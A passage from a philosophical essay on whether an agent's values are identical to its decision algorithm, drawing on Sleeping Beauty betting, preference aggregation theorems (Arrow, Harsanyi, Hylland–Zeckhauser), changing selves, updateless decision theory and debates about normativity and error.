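| Counts both and averages | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Counts both and adds | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A top price of 2/3 fits three of these combinations. As Armstrong points out, a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows CDT, so we can't deduce her credences or her decision theory from her acts alone. Changing the bet may not help us tell them apart. If the experimenters refund any ticket she buys on Tuesday, the thirder who counts only this ticket and the halfer who adds both lower their top price to 1/2. As with the two farmers, we could attribute the same choices to different beliefs or different values, and here to different decision theories as well.

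Some philosophers nevertheless use such bets to argue about what Beauty should believe. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns that agents may act strangely for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. But he proves that in "additive" games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected payout, as calculated before the game, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. With tickets at 60p, for example, the halfer refuses to buy, although a policy of buying would earn her 1 − (1.5 × 0.6) = £0.10 on average. Conitzer doesn't think this result necessarily settles what Beauty should believe.

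*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where she is could always follow the policy that looked best in advance. It requires these beliefs to be independent of her utility function. This restriction is sensible because without it, we could give Beauty a credence of 2/3 when she cares about the total and 1/2 when she cares about the average, and her "belief" would only reflect what she cares about.

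### Who counts as "me"?

Beauty's concern for other people can change her price. Suppose she wants to maximize average welfare across everyone, including ten people who have nothing to do with the experiment. On tails, a gain of 2(1 − *x*) is shared among twelve people, and on heads, a loss of *x* is shared among eleven. Her top price is then about 65p instead of 50p, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as the number of bystanders grows.

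If Beauty is selfish, her price depends on what she considers to be herself. In one of Armstrong's variants, nobody exists before the coin toss. Heads creates either Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. They are identical except for their names, and each gets the usual offer. If Beauty cares only about the person with her own body, a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. If she cares about her own mind instead, she regards Snow White in that world as herself.

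| | Probability | Value if her body is what counts | Value if her mind is what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1/2 − (3/4)*x* | 1/2 − *x* |

She pays up to 2/3 if her body is what counts and up to 1/2 if her mind is. Philosophers usually ask what makes someone the same person and then infer whom a selfish agent should care about. Armstrong thinks we should instead start with an agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them. If he is right, even what "me" refers to may depend partly on what she values.

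Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders by using only the coin's ordinary probabilities, the agent's utilities and the links between her decision and other people's. He calls a link "self-confirming" if it becomes true when both agents believe in it. For example, if Monday's and Tuesday's Beauty both believe they will decide alike, they will, but if both believe they will decide differently, they will still reason in the same way and reach the same decision. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming link with anyone who would also accept it, and then maximizes expected utility.

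Here too, agents with the same values can use different algorithms. One Beauty follows Armstrong's theory and never considers how likely tails is now that she is awake. Another follows CDT and has a credence of 2/3 in tails. Both want as much total money as possible, and both pay up to 2/3 for a ticket.

### Working out what one wants

Unlike Dora, Ella and Beauty, people often don't know what they want. Suppose Alice thinks she owes an employee, Bob, a larger bonus if she had a chance to recommend him for a better project and didn't take it. She then appoints a deputy to make such decisions. If the deputy had a chance to recommend Bob but Alice had none, it is unclear whether she wants Bob to get the larger bonus. The condition in her rule is "if *I* could have recommended him", and she has never considered whether "I" includes someone acting for her.

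Other cases are harder to settle. A traveller can go to Glasgow by train, or by a machine that destroys her body and builds an exact copy there. The machine horrifies her, and she may not know why. One explanation is that she cares about her conscious life continuing and wrongly thinks it would end with her body. Another is that she cares about this particular body, and would still care about it if she understood the machine perfectly.

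A friend might tell her that, on the simplest theory, she is a pattern, which the machine preserves. She could answer that simplicity is a good standard for learning what the world is like, but she doesn't have to use it to decide what to care about. Two travellers could start with the same horror, reflect on it by different standards and make opposite choices without either making a factual mistake. This suggests that how people work out their values may be part of those values.

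Whether a program that an agent uses is part of its values depends on how its goal is defined. Suppose a robot's goal is to paint a fence red if 2,021 is a prime number and blue if it isn't. A bug makes its program for testing primes report that 2,021 is prime. In fact 2,021 is 43 × 47, so the robot fails to achieve its goal if it paints the fence red, and it has a reason to accept a corrected program. A second robot has the same faulty program, but its goal is to paint the fence red if *that program* reports that 2,021 is prime. The program is therefore part of the second robot's goal, though not the first's. The second robot achieves its goal by painting the fence red, and correcting the program's answer would make that goal harder to achieve.

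People seem to be like both robots. Someone who decides late at night that she has never liked her job, but finds in the morning that she does, will probably say that she was tired and got it wrong. She treats her late-night thinking as an unreliable way of finding out what she wants, just as the robot with the goal about 2,021 should treat its faulty program. But when the traveller has slept well, understands the machine and still finds two ways of thinking about it equally respectable, there may be no calculation, like 43 × 47, that shows which is correct. If she then adopts one of them, we can reasonably count that standard among her values. This partly supports the identity claim, but only for the standards she would stand by, and her algorithm also determines what she concludes when she is tired.

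## Combining the preferences of several agents

Dora and Ella wanted the same thing but had to follow different rules. Committee members are often in the reverse position, since they follow the same voting procedure but may want different things. If an agent's values are its decision algorithm, the committee's values are its voting procedure, and it is unclear how those values relate to what the members want. The same problem arises for a person torn between two desires.

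### Distant agents that strike a bargain

The slogan "the agent is the way it decides" comes from a 2012 LessWrong discussion of whether all sufficiently wise agents might end up pursuing a single mixture of everyone's values, even if they were too far apart to interact.

Suppose Fern wants as many gardens as possible to exist, Lars wants as many libraries as possible to exist, and neither minds where the gardens or libraries are. Fern and Lars live in different galaxies and can't communicate, but each knows what the other wants and how the other decides.

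| | Gardens, if it builds only gardens | Libraries, if it builds only libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Fern's galaxy | 4 | 10 |
| Lars's galaxy | 10 | 4 |

Suppose Fern wants gardens and Lars wants libraries. Fern can build either 4 gardens or 10 libraries, and Lars can build either 4 libraries or 10 gardens. If they each build what they want, there will be 4 of each. If they each build what is easiest, there will be 10 of each, which both prefer. Fern would do better still if they both built gardens, since there would be 14 gardens and no libraries. Lars has the same incentive to build libraries, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each may cooperate if they can predict that the other will do the same.

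Both then act on the rule "build as many things as possible, whether gardens or libraries". Someone who saw Fern fill her galaxy with libraries might well conclude that she loves libraries.

One participant asked how an agent's own values get into such a mixture, since he thought they must still show in its decisions or in the reasons for them. Another replied that the values enter before the decision, when each agent works out which bargain to expect. Many different values can lead to the same decision, so looking only at an agent's decisions loses most of the information about its values. The first participant answered that an agent makes other decisions besides its public act. Its initial construction matters too, and its later decisions gradually reveal more about it.

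This answer seems right about Fern and Lars. If Fern learned that the other galaxy was empty, she would build gardens, while Lars in her place would build libraries. They act alike but have different policies, so they aren't a counterexample to any of the three claims about values and algorithms.

One way to define an agent's values is by what it would do if there were nobody to bargain with. The first participant distrusted this test because an agent can also decide what it would do in situations that never arise. If others used these hypothetical choices to set the terms of a bargain, the agent would have a reason to change its choices.

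The case is harder if Fern and Lars make the bargain permanent by rewriting themselves to build as many things as possible whatever happens. Their successors could run identical code. If Fern's successor still wanted gardens and Lars's still wanted libraries, all three claims would be false. But nothing in Fern's successor favours gardens, and it would go on building libraries even if the other galaxy turned out to be empty. It is more natural to say that Fern replaced herself with an agent with different values, because she expected this to produce more gardens.

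Two agents will bargain only if both can gain. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists want to protect nature. Each side gets a value of 60 for certain if they agree to use only the methods that do the least damage to what the ecologists care about, compared with an expected value of 50 if they fight for control. But if Lars wanted as *few* gardens as possible, every gain for Fern would be a loss for him. As one participant in the 2012 exchange pointed out, agents in such a zero-sum conflict have nothing to bargain over. So wisdom alone won't bring every agent to act on the same mixture.

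### Procedures with no ranking behind them

A group may have a definite procedure for choosing that doesn't express any ranking of outcomes. Ines, Joel and Kim share a house and want one pet.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Dog | Cat | Rabbit |
| Joel | Cat | Rabbit | Dog |
| Kim | Rabbit | Dog | Cat |

Among Ines, Joel and Kim, a majority prefers a dog to a cat (Ines and Kim), a cat to a rabbit (Ines and Joel), and a rabbit to a dog (Joel and Kim).

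Suppose they vote on two animals at a time, in alphabetical order. The dog beats the cat, and then the rabbit beats the dog, so they get a rabbit. But if the shop has no dogs, the cat beats the rabbit. The household's choice between a cat and a rabbit depends on whether the shop has dogs, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

If they had voted on the dog and the rabbit first, they would have ended up with a cat. Changing the order of the votes changes the choice, although Ines, Joel and Kim still want the same things. A defender of the identity claim can reply that the *household's* values have changed, since the household is an agent in its own right. She said much the same about the chess engines with different search depths, and the reply has a similar drawback here, because she has to say that a household that votes in reverse alphabetical order has different values from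 one that votes in alphabetical order.

A single person can get into the same position. Someone might compare jobs by pay, interest and distance from home, and prefer whichever job is better on at least two of these. For some sets of three jobs, she will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. She then has no ranking of the jobs, even though she has three clear concerns and a definite way of combining them. Some people defend such choices as reasonable.

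The trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out the three conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on any method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- No individual's ranking is always the group's ranking.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

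Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method that works for every set of individual rankings meets all three conditions. A group that wants a ranking must therefore drop at least one condition or use a method that fails for some sets of individual rankings.

### Harsanyi's theorem

One way out is to use more information than rankings contain. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. It has three conditions:

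- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Everyone must also use the same probabilities. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers any change that benefits one member and harms nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

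Suppose Lena and Omar are deciding about a pet:

| | Lena's utility | Omar's utility | Equal weights | Lena counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| No pet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They get a cat if their utilities are weighted equally, and a dog if Lena's gets triple weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which depend on how one unit of her utility compares with one of his and on whose wishes should count for more.

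Two other people might both give a dog 0.5, a cat 0.6 and no pet 0.5. With equal weights, their total for each option is the same as Lena and Omar's. A procedure that maximizes this total will therefore make the same choice for a couple who disagree as for a couple who agree completely. We can predict the group's choice from its utility function, but we can't work out what any member wants.

The condition people most often reject is that a *group* must satisfy the independence axiom. With equal weights, tossing a coin between a dog and no pet scores 1, the same as simply getting the dog. Yet Omar might reasonably complain if Lena got her way without a toss. As in the case of the hospital with one kidney and two patients, no weighted sum ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results.

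Critics of independence also argue that rational agents should be able to keep to a procedure they have agreed on. If they are right, a group can care about having a fair procedure as well as about the results. This gives some support to the identity claim, since part of the group's procedure would then be among its values, but only for procedures that the members care about, and nobody in the shared house cares about alphabetical order.

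### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree about the probabilities. If they don't, the obvious method is to average their credences and utilities separately and maximize expected utility with the results, but this can lead a group to reject something that every member wants.

Asha and Bill are thinking of going to a football match. Asha supports the home team and is 90% confident that it will win. Bill supports the visitors and gives the home team only a 10% chance. (There are no draws.) Going to the match is worth +1 to each of them if their team wins and −1 if it loses.

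| | Credence in a home win | Utility if home team wins | Utility if it loses | Expected utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −1) = 0.8 |
| Bill | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | (0.1 × −1) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If staying at home is worth 0.1 to both, they both want to go, but an agent with their average credences and utilities would stay at home.

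Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* that other ways of combining beliefs and values separately don't solve the problem. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief everyone shares, and never chooses an option when another is better for everyone. The only way to combine beliefs that meets these conditions is to make one person a dictator, whose beliefs always become the group's. Asha and Bill's group would need more than a dictator over beliefs. If it adopts Asha's credence of 0.9 but still averages the utilities, it scores going at 0, so it would also have to give her utilities more weight than Bill's. In 1995 Philippe Mongin used Savage's axioms to show that even fairly weak conditions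 of this kind lead to dictatorship.

One response is that Asha and Bill's agreement shouldn't count for much. They both want to go only because each expects the other to be disappointed, and they can't both be good judges of football. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require society to follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree about the relevant probabilities. They show that society can then average both beliefs and utilities. Their weaker requirement seems sensible if the group's purpose is to make good decisions, but it has less appeal if the purpose is to serve Asha and Bill as they see things, since both would resent having to stay at home.

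Averaging credences causes a further problem when the group learns something, because the result depends on whether the members average before or after they update. Suppose Asha and Bill hear that the visitors' goalkeeper is ill, which is four times as likely if the home team is going to win as if it isn't. Asha's odds rise from 9 to 36, a credence of about 0.97, and Bill's rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a credence of about 0.31. The average of their new credences is 0.64. But if the group had started with their average credence of 0.5 and updated on the same news, it would have reached 0.8.

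We can avoid this by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product. The mean is √(9 × 1/9) = 1 before the news and √(36 × 4/9) = 4 afterwards. These odds correspond to credences of 0.5 and 0.8, so the order no longer matters. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under modest conditions, a group can both maximize expected utility and update correctly only if it combines values by weighted sums and beliefs geometrically. Asha and Bill would still stay at home, however, because their combined credence before the news is still 0.5 and the average utilities are still 0.

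Another approach is to average their *expected* utilities, which gives 0.8 for going. The group then always respects unanimous preferences, but it no longer has beliefs separate from its values. Suppose a household robot will cook dinner after the match, and choosing the meal is worth 1 to each of them. If they toss a coin for it, each expects 0.5. If they agree that Asha will choose after a home win and Bill will choose otherwise, each expects 0.9. So a robot that serves them both as well as possible, judged by each person's own beliefs and preferences, will follow Asha's tastes if the home team wins and Bill's otherwise.

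The robot follows one policy throughout, though someone who saw only the dinners might think that its values depended on football. After a home win, it gives a weight of 0.9 to Asha's wishes and 0.1 to Bill's. We could describe these numbers as the couple's beliefs about the match or as the robot's degrees of concern for the two people, much as in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. People who treat values as a separate component of every agent have trouble identifying that component in this robot. They could say that it values serving both Asha and Bill, but that describes its whole way of weighing their wishes.

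Beliefs and values still differ in an important way as inputs to such a procedure. Pettigrew imagines making a decision on behalf of a group. If everyone has the same utilities but different credences, he can ask for their credences, learn what he can from them, and then act on his own credences. You might think he has judged badly, but you couldn't call him unfair, because everyone's credences share the aim of being true. You could call him unfair if your utilities differed from his and he acted only on his own. This is a good reason not to count the gamblers' priors about a coin among their values.

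The argument assumes that there is no single correct utility function. If there were one, people's utilities could be estimates of it, and a group could combine them as it combines beliefs. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but he finds it implausible that there is an objective fact about exactly how much better a life of self-direction is than a life of conformity.

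### One person as a group of selves

Pettigrew is mainly interested in people whose values change. In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would leave her too little freedom. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

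Suppose that by Aneri's present values, conservation work is worth 7 and police work 3, but by the values she would acquire in the police, police work is worth 7.5. Her values wouldn't change if she took the conservation job. She should take that job if only her present self counts, and join the police if only her future self counts. Pettigrew thinks neither self should decide alone. He treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group, and combines their utilities in a weighted average. If Aneri's present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, police work scores 3*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*). This is higher than the conservation job's score of 7 only if *w* is below 1/9.

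The example is awkward for the identity claim. Aneri's algorithm already includes how she would come to think after years in the police. If her values are that whole algorithm, they won't change when she joins, and her problem disappears. A defender could reply that Aneri's values are only the procedure she would use today. But the defender then has to separate the part of the algorithm that chooses today from the part that governs how Aneri will change, which is a step towards treating values as one component of the algorithm.

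The weights an agent gives to its present and future selves better support the view that its values are the algorithm it uses to choose. Two people could have the same present utilities and expect them to change in the same ways, but give different weights to their future selves. They would then choose different careers without disagreeing about any fact. We would naturally say that they differ in how much they value living by their present ideals. If so, the difference in how they combine their values is itself a difference in values.

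Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, treats a decision theory as a voting rule, with the agent's possible future selves as the voters. In Newcomb's problem, one possible self has taken only the opaque box and is confident that it is full, while the other has taken both boxes and is confident that the opaque one is empty. Each believes that taking both boxes gets $1,000 more than taking one, so they vote unanimously for both boxes. EDT still recommends taking only the opaque box, because it scores each act only by what the self who performs it expects to get.

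The voters can also form a cycle. Suppose an agent who wants only money must take a red, green or blue box, and a very reliable predictor has filled the boxes as follows:

| Predicted choice | Red box | Green box | Blue box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £0 | £100 | £50 |
| Green | £50 | £0 | £100 |
| Blue | £100 | £50 | £0 |

The self who has taken red ranks green first and red last. The self who has taken green ranks blue first and green last, and the self who has taken blue ranks red first and blue last. Two of the three selves prefer green to blue, two prefer blue to red, and two prefer red to green.

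These selves are like the housemates, except that they all want the same thing. They vote differently only because each has different evidence about where the money is. So disagreement among an agent's possible selves about what to do doesn't show that her values conflict.

Briggs compares EDT, CDT and Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory", which scores each act against a benchmark for each way the world might be. Each seems to give the wrong answer in some case where the other two seem right. Briggs argues that this is to be expected, because no decision rule can do everything we want, just as no voting rule can. But when all the selves have the same preferences, every plausible rule gives the same answer, and the tickle defence suggests that they do have the same preferences in a wide range of ordinary decisions.

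In a LessWrong discussion of the article, one commenter objects that we shouldn't do whatever our future selves would approve of, since someone who takes an addictive drug may be glad that she did. Another replies that Briggs is concerned with choices that change what an agent believes, not what she wants. A third suggests that the paradoxes might disappear, as they do in Arrow's case, if the voters could express how strongly they prefer each option. The reply is that Briggs's result uses only the voters' rankings but still applies to theories that consider strength of preference.

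### Values that reach into other worlds

A person can also bargain between two of her desires across the different worlds she could have been in. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance* describes an example by Scott Garrabrant in which one part of a person wants to improve the world and another wants to play video games. She could have been in any of five worlds, numbered by how much good an hour of her work would do. Garrabrant combines the two desires by *Nash bargaining*, which multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them. The desire to help has twice the bargaining power, so he squares its gain.

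| Worlds in which she works | Total good done | Worlds in which she plays | (Good done)² × worlds of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |

The best plan is to work all day in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and play all day in worlds 1 and 2. Someone who watched her in world 2 would see no sign that she wanted to help anyone. If the good done were a million times greater, every score would be multiplied by the same factor, so the best plan wouldn't change. With a weighted sum, a desire with such large stakes could determine everything she does.

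The essay *Geometric UDT* applies this idea to a problem about updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose a machine has to serve humans but doesn't yet know whether they value puppies or rainbows. It considers each equally likely and will find out within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected utility of (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 100) = 95, while always making rainbows scores 50. So under UDT, the machine should find out what humans want and act on it.

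But human values might reach into other worlds. If humans value puppies, perhaps they also want there to be puppies in the world where humans would have valued rainbows, and care about that world as much as their own. The essay calls such values "nosy neighbours". The sums then change:

| Policy | Value if humans value puppies | Value if humans value rainbows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
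| Always make puppies | 90 + 90 = 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now recommends always making rainbows. The machine would carry on even after discovering that humans love puppies and have no interest in rainbows.

Some apparent examples of caring about a world that isn't real are only ordinary uncertainty. Someone who has learned that cows have feelings might say that eating them would still be wrong if she had learned the opposite, but she may just mean that she could have been misinformed. People can also care about things that represent other worlds, such as a detailed simulation or a mathematical structure. It isn't obviously irrational to hope that cruelty would fail even in a universe whose inhabitants had decided to value it.

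*Geometric UDT* treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, the machine follows the policy of an agent that updates on what it learns, and makes whichever thing humans value. Otherwise it picks the policy with the largest product of gains over this fallback. Here neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the machine can do no better than the fallback, which rules out always making rainbows. If puppies had been easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, both hypotheses could have gained from a swap, as Fern and Lars did.

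The resulting policy still maximizes expected utility, but with different probabilities from the ones the machine started with. In this example, the fallback ties for best if puppies have a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53, instead of 0.5. The essay describes this as replacing an "honest" prior with a "fair" one. The method has a serious limitation when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero, and the machine has no reason to accept improvements that would help all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change is better for all of them.

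A critic in the comments thinks that always making rainbows was the right answer. If, under either hypothesis, humans don't care which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The essay's author agrees if the even split describes what humans *want*. But if it describes uncertainty about which of the two they want, always making rainbows would be an avoidable disaster for humans who turn out to value puppies. The critic doubts that this distinction holds if humans really do care equally about the two worlds under both hypotheses.

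The same numbers could belong to someone who values both things or to someone who values one of them and doesn't know which. The machine's case isn't a counterexample to the determination claim, because its uncertainty is about the humans it serves. A person who is unsure of her own values is a harder case. If something in her makes it true that she values puppies, it is presumably part of how she would decide after enough reflection, so a complete description of her algorithm would include it. If nothing does, it is hard to see what she could be wrong about, and the critic's advice to make rainbows looks much better.

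## Whether "should" can be grounded in what an agent does

Someone who is unsure what she values can get the answer wrong only if something other than her answer makes it right. The same is true of someone deciding what to do. Suppose Priya leaves work with a letter in her bag, meaning to post it, and walks straight past the postbox while thinking about dinner. She would say that she should have posted it. If her values are her decision algorithm, it is hard to see how she could be right:

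1. An agent should do what its values recommend.
2. An agent's values are its decision algorithm.
3. What an algorithm recommends is what it outputs.
4. An agent does what its algorithm outputs.

It follows that no agent ever does anything it shouldn't. Given everything Priya had seen that day, her algorithm's output was "keep walking", so she should have kept walking. By the same reasoning, the shallow chess engine should have given up its queen for a pawn.

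"Should" here means only "should, by the agent's own lights". Whether those lights are any good is a further question.

The argument is a problem for the identity claim but not for the two weaker claims. According to the determination claim, the chess engine's program determines its values, but those values could be its scoring rule, which gives a higher score to a move the program doesn't make. The correspondence claim also allows an agent to act against its values. Economists who define preferences as patterns in choices face a similar problem, because on that definition a person can't choose against her preferences.

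### Can there be a rule that nobody can break?

Many philosophers think a principle can guide an agent's choices only if the agent could fail to follow it. Fix, in *The Error Condition*, illustrates this with two kinds of law. A piece of fruit that falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows shows that the law is false, whereas someone who drives on the left in America breaks traffic law without changing it. On the argument about Priya, "do what your values recommend" is a law of the first kind, because whenever she seems to break it, we have to revise our account of her values.

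Korsgaard holds in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that imperatives are for beings who may or may not follow them. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she uses this idea against the view that reason requires us to satisfy our own desires as fully as possible, and that what we "really" want is whatever fits this aim. On that view, an addict doesn't really want heroin, just as someone who mistakes a glass of vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink it. Korsgaard finds the claim about the addict absurd, because the addict obviously does want heroin.

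She also distinguishes making a mistake from being irrational. A woman who adds vermouth and olives to the vinegar is acting sensibly given what she believes, and only her belief needs correcting. If everyone wanted only what made them happy, all bad choices would be mistakes of this kind. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be only a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

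A defender of the identity claim can explain the vinegar case. The woman's algorithm would have produced a different output if she had smelled the glass, so in a sense she should have left it alone. But suppose a man knows he needs a dentist, has the number and a free afternoon, and doesn't ring. His algorithm had all the relevant facts as input, and its output was still not to ring. In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell says Korsgaard thinks Hume overlooked the possibility of this kind of failure, in which someone ignores an obvious and available means to his end. The identity claim also seems to exclude that possibility.

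It is less clear that every principle must be one its followers can break. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three versions of the requirement:

- The *logical* version: some kind of action would break the principle, whether or not this agent can do it.
- The *weak imperatival* version: this agent can do such an action, even if only because of a false belief.
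- The *strong imperatival* version: this agent can do it through an error in acting, not just in believing.

Lavin accepts only the logical version. He argues that someone could become so good at acting well that she no longer went wrong, and the principles she followed would still apply to her. He also points out a difficulty for Korsgaard and others who think being an agent partly consists in a capacity to follow certain principles. If being an agent also partly consisted in a capacity to break those principles, it would commit an agent to following them no more than to breaking them.

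Fix replies that breaking a principle isn't a separate capacity from following it. Only something that can walk can trip, but tripping isn't another skill. The answer 2 is wrong if someone is adding 36 and 18 but right if she is dividing them, so what she is doing sets the standard that her errors fall short of. Some errors don't come from false beliefs. In an example Fix takes from J. L. Austin, a soldier hears "right turn", knows his right from his left, and turns left anyway. Fix therefore defends a version of the strong requirement, which he thinks is compatible with perfect skill because outside forces can still make a perfectly skilled agent fail. This last step is less convincing, since an agent knocked over by a tornado hasn't made the kind of error that worried Korsgaard.

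Whether the identity claim violates the logical version depends on whether we hold the agent's algorithm fixed. Suppose a diner's algorithm outputs "soup". If we hold that algorithm fixed, ordering salad would break the rule "do what your algorithm outputs", although she will never order it. But if her algorithm is whatever leads to what she does, then had she ordered salad, her algorithm would have output "salad". No order could then have broken the rule, so the rule fails even the logical version.

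Philosophers also disagree about why we should accept any version of the requirement. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, rejects the idea that it follows from the nature of rules. It finds better support in what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, which we feel towards people who fall short of what we can demand of them. These attitudes explain why morality must allow for failure, but they are weaker support for a requirement on every agent, since nobody resents a chess engine for losing its queen. Priya's case doesn't depend on the general principle, because it is more plausible that she should have posted the letter than that all four premises are true.

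Philosophers who derive morality from the nature of agency have a similar problem. If following the moral law is part of what makes someone an agent, a person who acts badly seems not to be really acting. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, answers by distinguishing constitutive rules from regulative ones. A constitutive rule makes an activity what it is, so someone who moves a bishop like a knight isn't playing chess. A regulative rule governs something that exists without it, as traffic law governs driving. If we treat Priya's algorithm as a regulative rule, it needs something to regulate, and her body is the obvious candidate.

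### A slip as a malfunction

On this account, the fourth premise is false. An agent's algorithm is distinct from the body that runs it, and the body sometimes fails to do what the algorithm requires. Priya's algorithm required her to post the letter, but her brain ran it badly.

To say what an agent should have done by her own algorithm, we need to know which algorithm she was running. Saul Kripke raised a difficulty about this in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who, asked for 68 + 57, answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, to be consistent with her past use of "plus", she should have said 5. Perhaps she always meant *quus*, where *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both rules.

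She can't answer this by saying that she would have said 125 all along if asked, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one. If her rule is whatever yields all the answers she would give, then forgetting to carry is part of her rule and she never makes a mistake. As in the argument about Priya, knowing the whole policy doesn't help, because the policy includes the errors.

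Looking inside an agent may not settle whether it is malfunctioning. Suppose a calculator shows 5 whenever one of the numbers entered is 57 or more. If we open it and find a circuit that tests for 57, we will probably conclude that someone built it to do this. If we find a loose wire, we will probably conclude that it is broken. But the loose wire is as much a part of the machine as any other, and obeys the same laws of physics. Kripke thought that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, not just on the physical machine, and Priya has no designer.

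David Lewis suggested that some interpretations are better than others because they involve more natural properties, and addition is more natural than quus. This answer is reasonable for sums but less useful for conduct, where rival rules are often equally natural. "Keep your promises" and "keep your promises unless you are exhausted" are both easy to state, and many people's behaviour fits the second better. We still have to decide whether an exhausted man who breaks a promise has followed his rule or failed to follow it.

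If Priya found the letter ten minutes later and walked back, that would be better evidence of a slip, because her own procedure would have led her to treat passing the postbox as a mistake. But an act that undoes another isn't necessarily a correction. A man who drafts a resignation letter every Monday and deletes it every Tuesday may be coming to his senses on Tuesday or losing his nerve. To say which, we need to know which day's decision has authority over the other, and we can't learn that from the sequence of decisions.

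Even if we could identify malfunctions, they would explain only some errors. The shallow chess engine loses its queen even though its hardware runs its program exactly.

### What the agent would want in better conditions

Perhaps an algorithm instead recommends what it would output in better conditions, which may differ from what it actually outputs. Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it under ideal conditions, meaning that we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together.

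Smith's fully rational agent gives advice rather than simply setting an example. In a case Smith borrows from Gary Watson, a squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over in his present state, he may well hit her. His rational self would therefore want him to leave the court.

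On accounts like these, Priya can fail to do what she should, and so can the squash player. But it is hard to say what makes the conditions better. If they just include more information and more time to think, an agent may have more than one ideal self. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to put her old dog through an operation. She could spend a week with dogs that recovered and then a week with dogs that didn't, or the reverse. She would see the same animals either way, but the first week might affect how she saw the second. Either order would leave her fully informed, but what she wanted for the dog might depend on which order she chose.

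She could choose between them by her own standards for how to reflect. But she would have to apply those standards in some condition, and tired or frightened people endorse different standards than calm people do. Even if she could predict what every hypothetical version of herself would say, she would still have to decide which to listen to. Korsgaard has a similar complaint about "real" desires. She thinks that when we deliberate, we are trying to determine what we ought to want, not researching our own psychology.

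If "better" instead means "more rational", the account can give a definite answer, but it uses one standard of correctness to explain another. Smith can accept this because he doesn't claim to define reasons without normative terms, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to find what an agent should do in its algorithm alone. Smith also expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, those desires depend very little on the particular algorithm each person started with.

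The chess engine makes idealization look easier than it is. We can say that it should make the move it would make with unlimited search, because we have already separated its values from the rest of its program and know from its scoring rule what the search is for.

### Making sense of the agent as a whole

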